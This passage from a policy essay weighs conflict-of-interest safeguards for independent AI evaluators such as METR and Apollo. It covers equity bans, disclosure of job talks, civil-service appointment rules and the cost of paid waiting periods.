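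Apollo, by contrast, generally asks developers for a fair market fee, but it won't accept one that depends on the result. It also takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) requires anyone with a financial interest in a developer to stay out of evaluations of it. This rule clearly covers an evaluator who owns shares, but it may not cover Ana's talks about a job. That depends on how Apollo interprets "financial interest", because its listed norms include no separate rule on job moves.

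Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds a developer's condition that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they are evaluating. This would stop someone like Ben, who may still own shares in the developer he left, from assessing that developer until he sold them. It does less about Ana, whose shares would come with her next job. A simple addition would require evaluators to report job talks with a developer and move to another company's evaluation while the talks last. Apollo could do this fairly easily because it tests models from several developers. METR would find it harder if the evaluator were one of the six it has placed at Anthropic.

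British civil servants also have to follow the Business Appointment Rules, which are partly meant to prevent suspicion that the hope of a future job has influenced an official's work. Senior officials have to seek approval for any outside job they take within two years of leaving, and the government can impose conditions such as a waiting period. More junior staff generally need approval only in certain cases, for example if they had official dealings with their new employer. That could well apply to someone at the UK AI Security Institute who tested a company's models and then went to work there. The rules don't apply to METR or Apollo, which are not part of government.

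METR could afford a waiting period of its own. Paying departing evaluators for six months before they joined a developer they had tested would cost $200,000 each at a salary of $400,000, or $600,000 a year for three departures. That is less than 1% of the roughly $71 million METR recently raised in six months. The lost time would matter more, because the evaluators would not be testing models or teaching newcomers. A waiting period could also put off applicants, as Charnock and colleagues concede.

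An evaluator who expects shares worth more than $1 million would probably still want the job after a six-month wait. Higher pay at the testers gives evaluators less reason to leave, and METR already offers high pay. A government institute has much less room to raise salaries, and no realistic salary would match the shares if a developer's value kept rising. Testers could publish each year how many evaluators left and how many of them joined a developer, which would cost almost nothing and would replace the invented departure rates with real ones.
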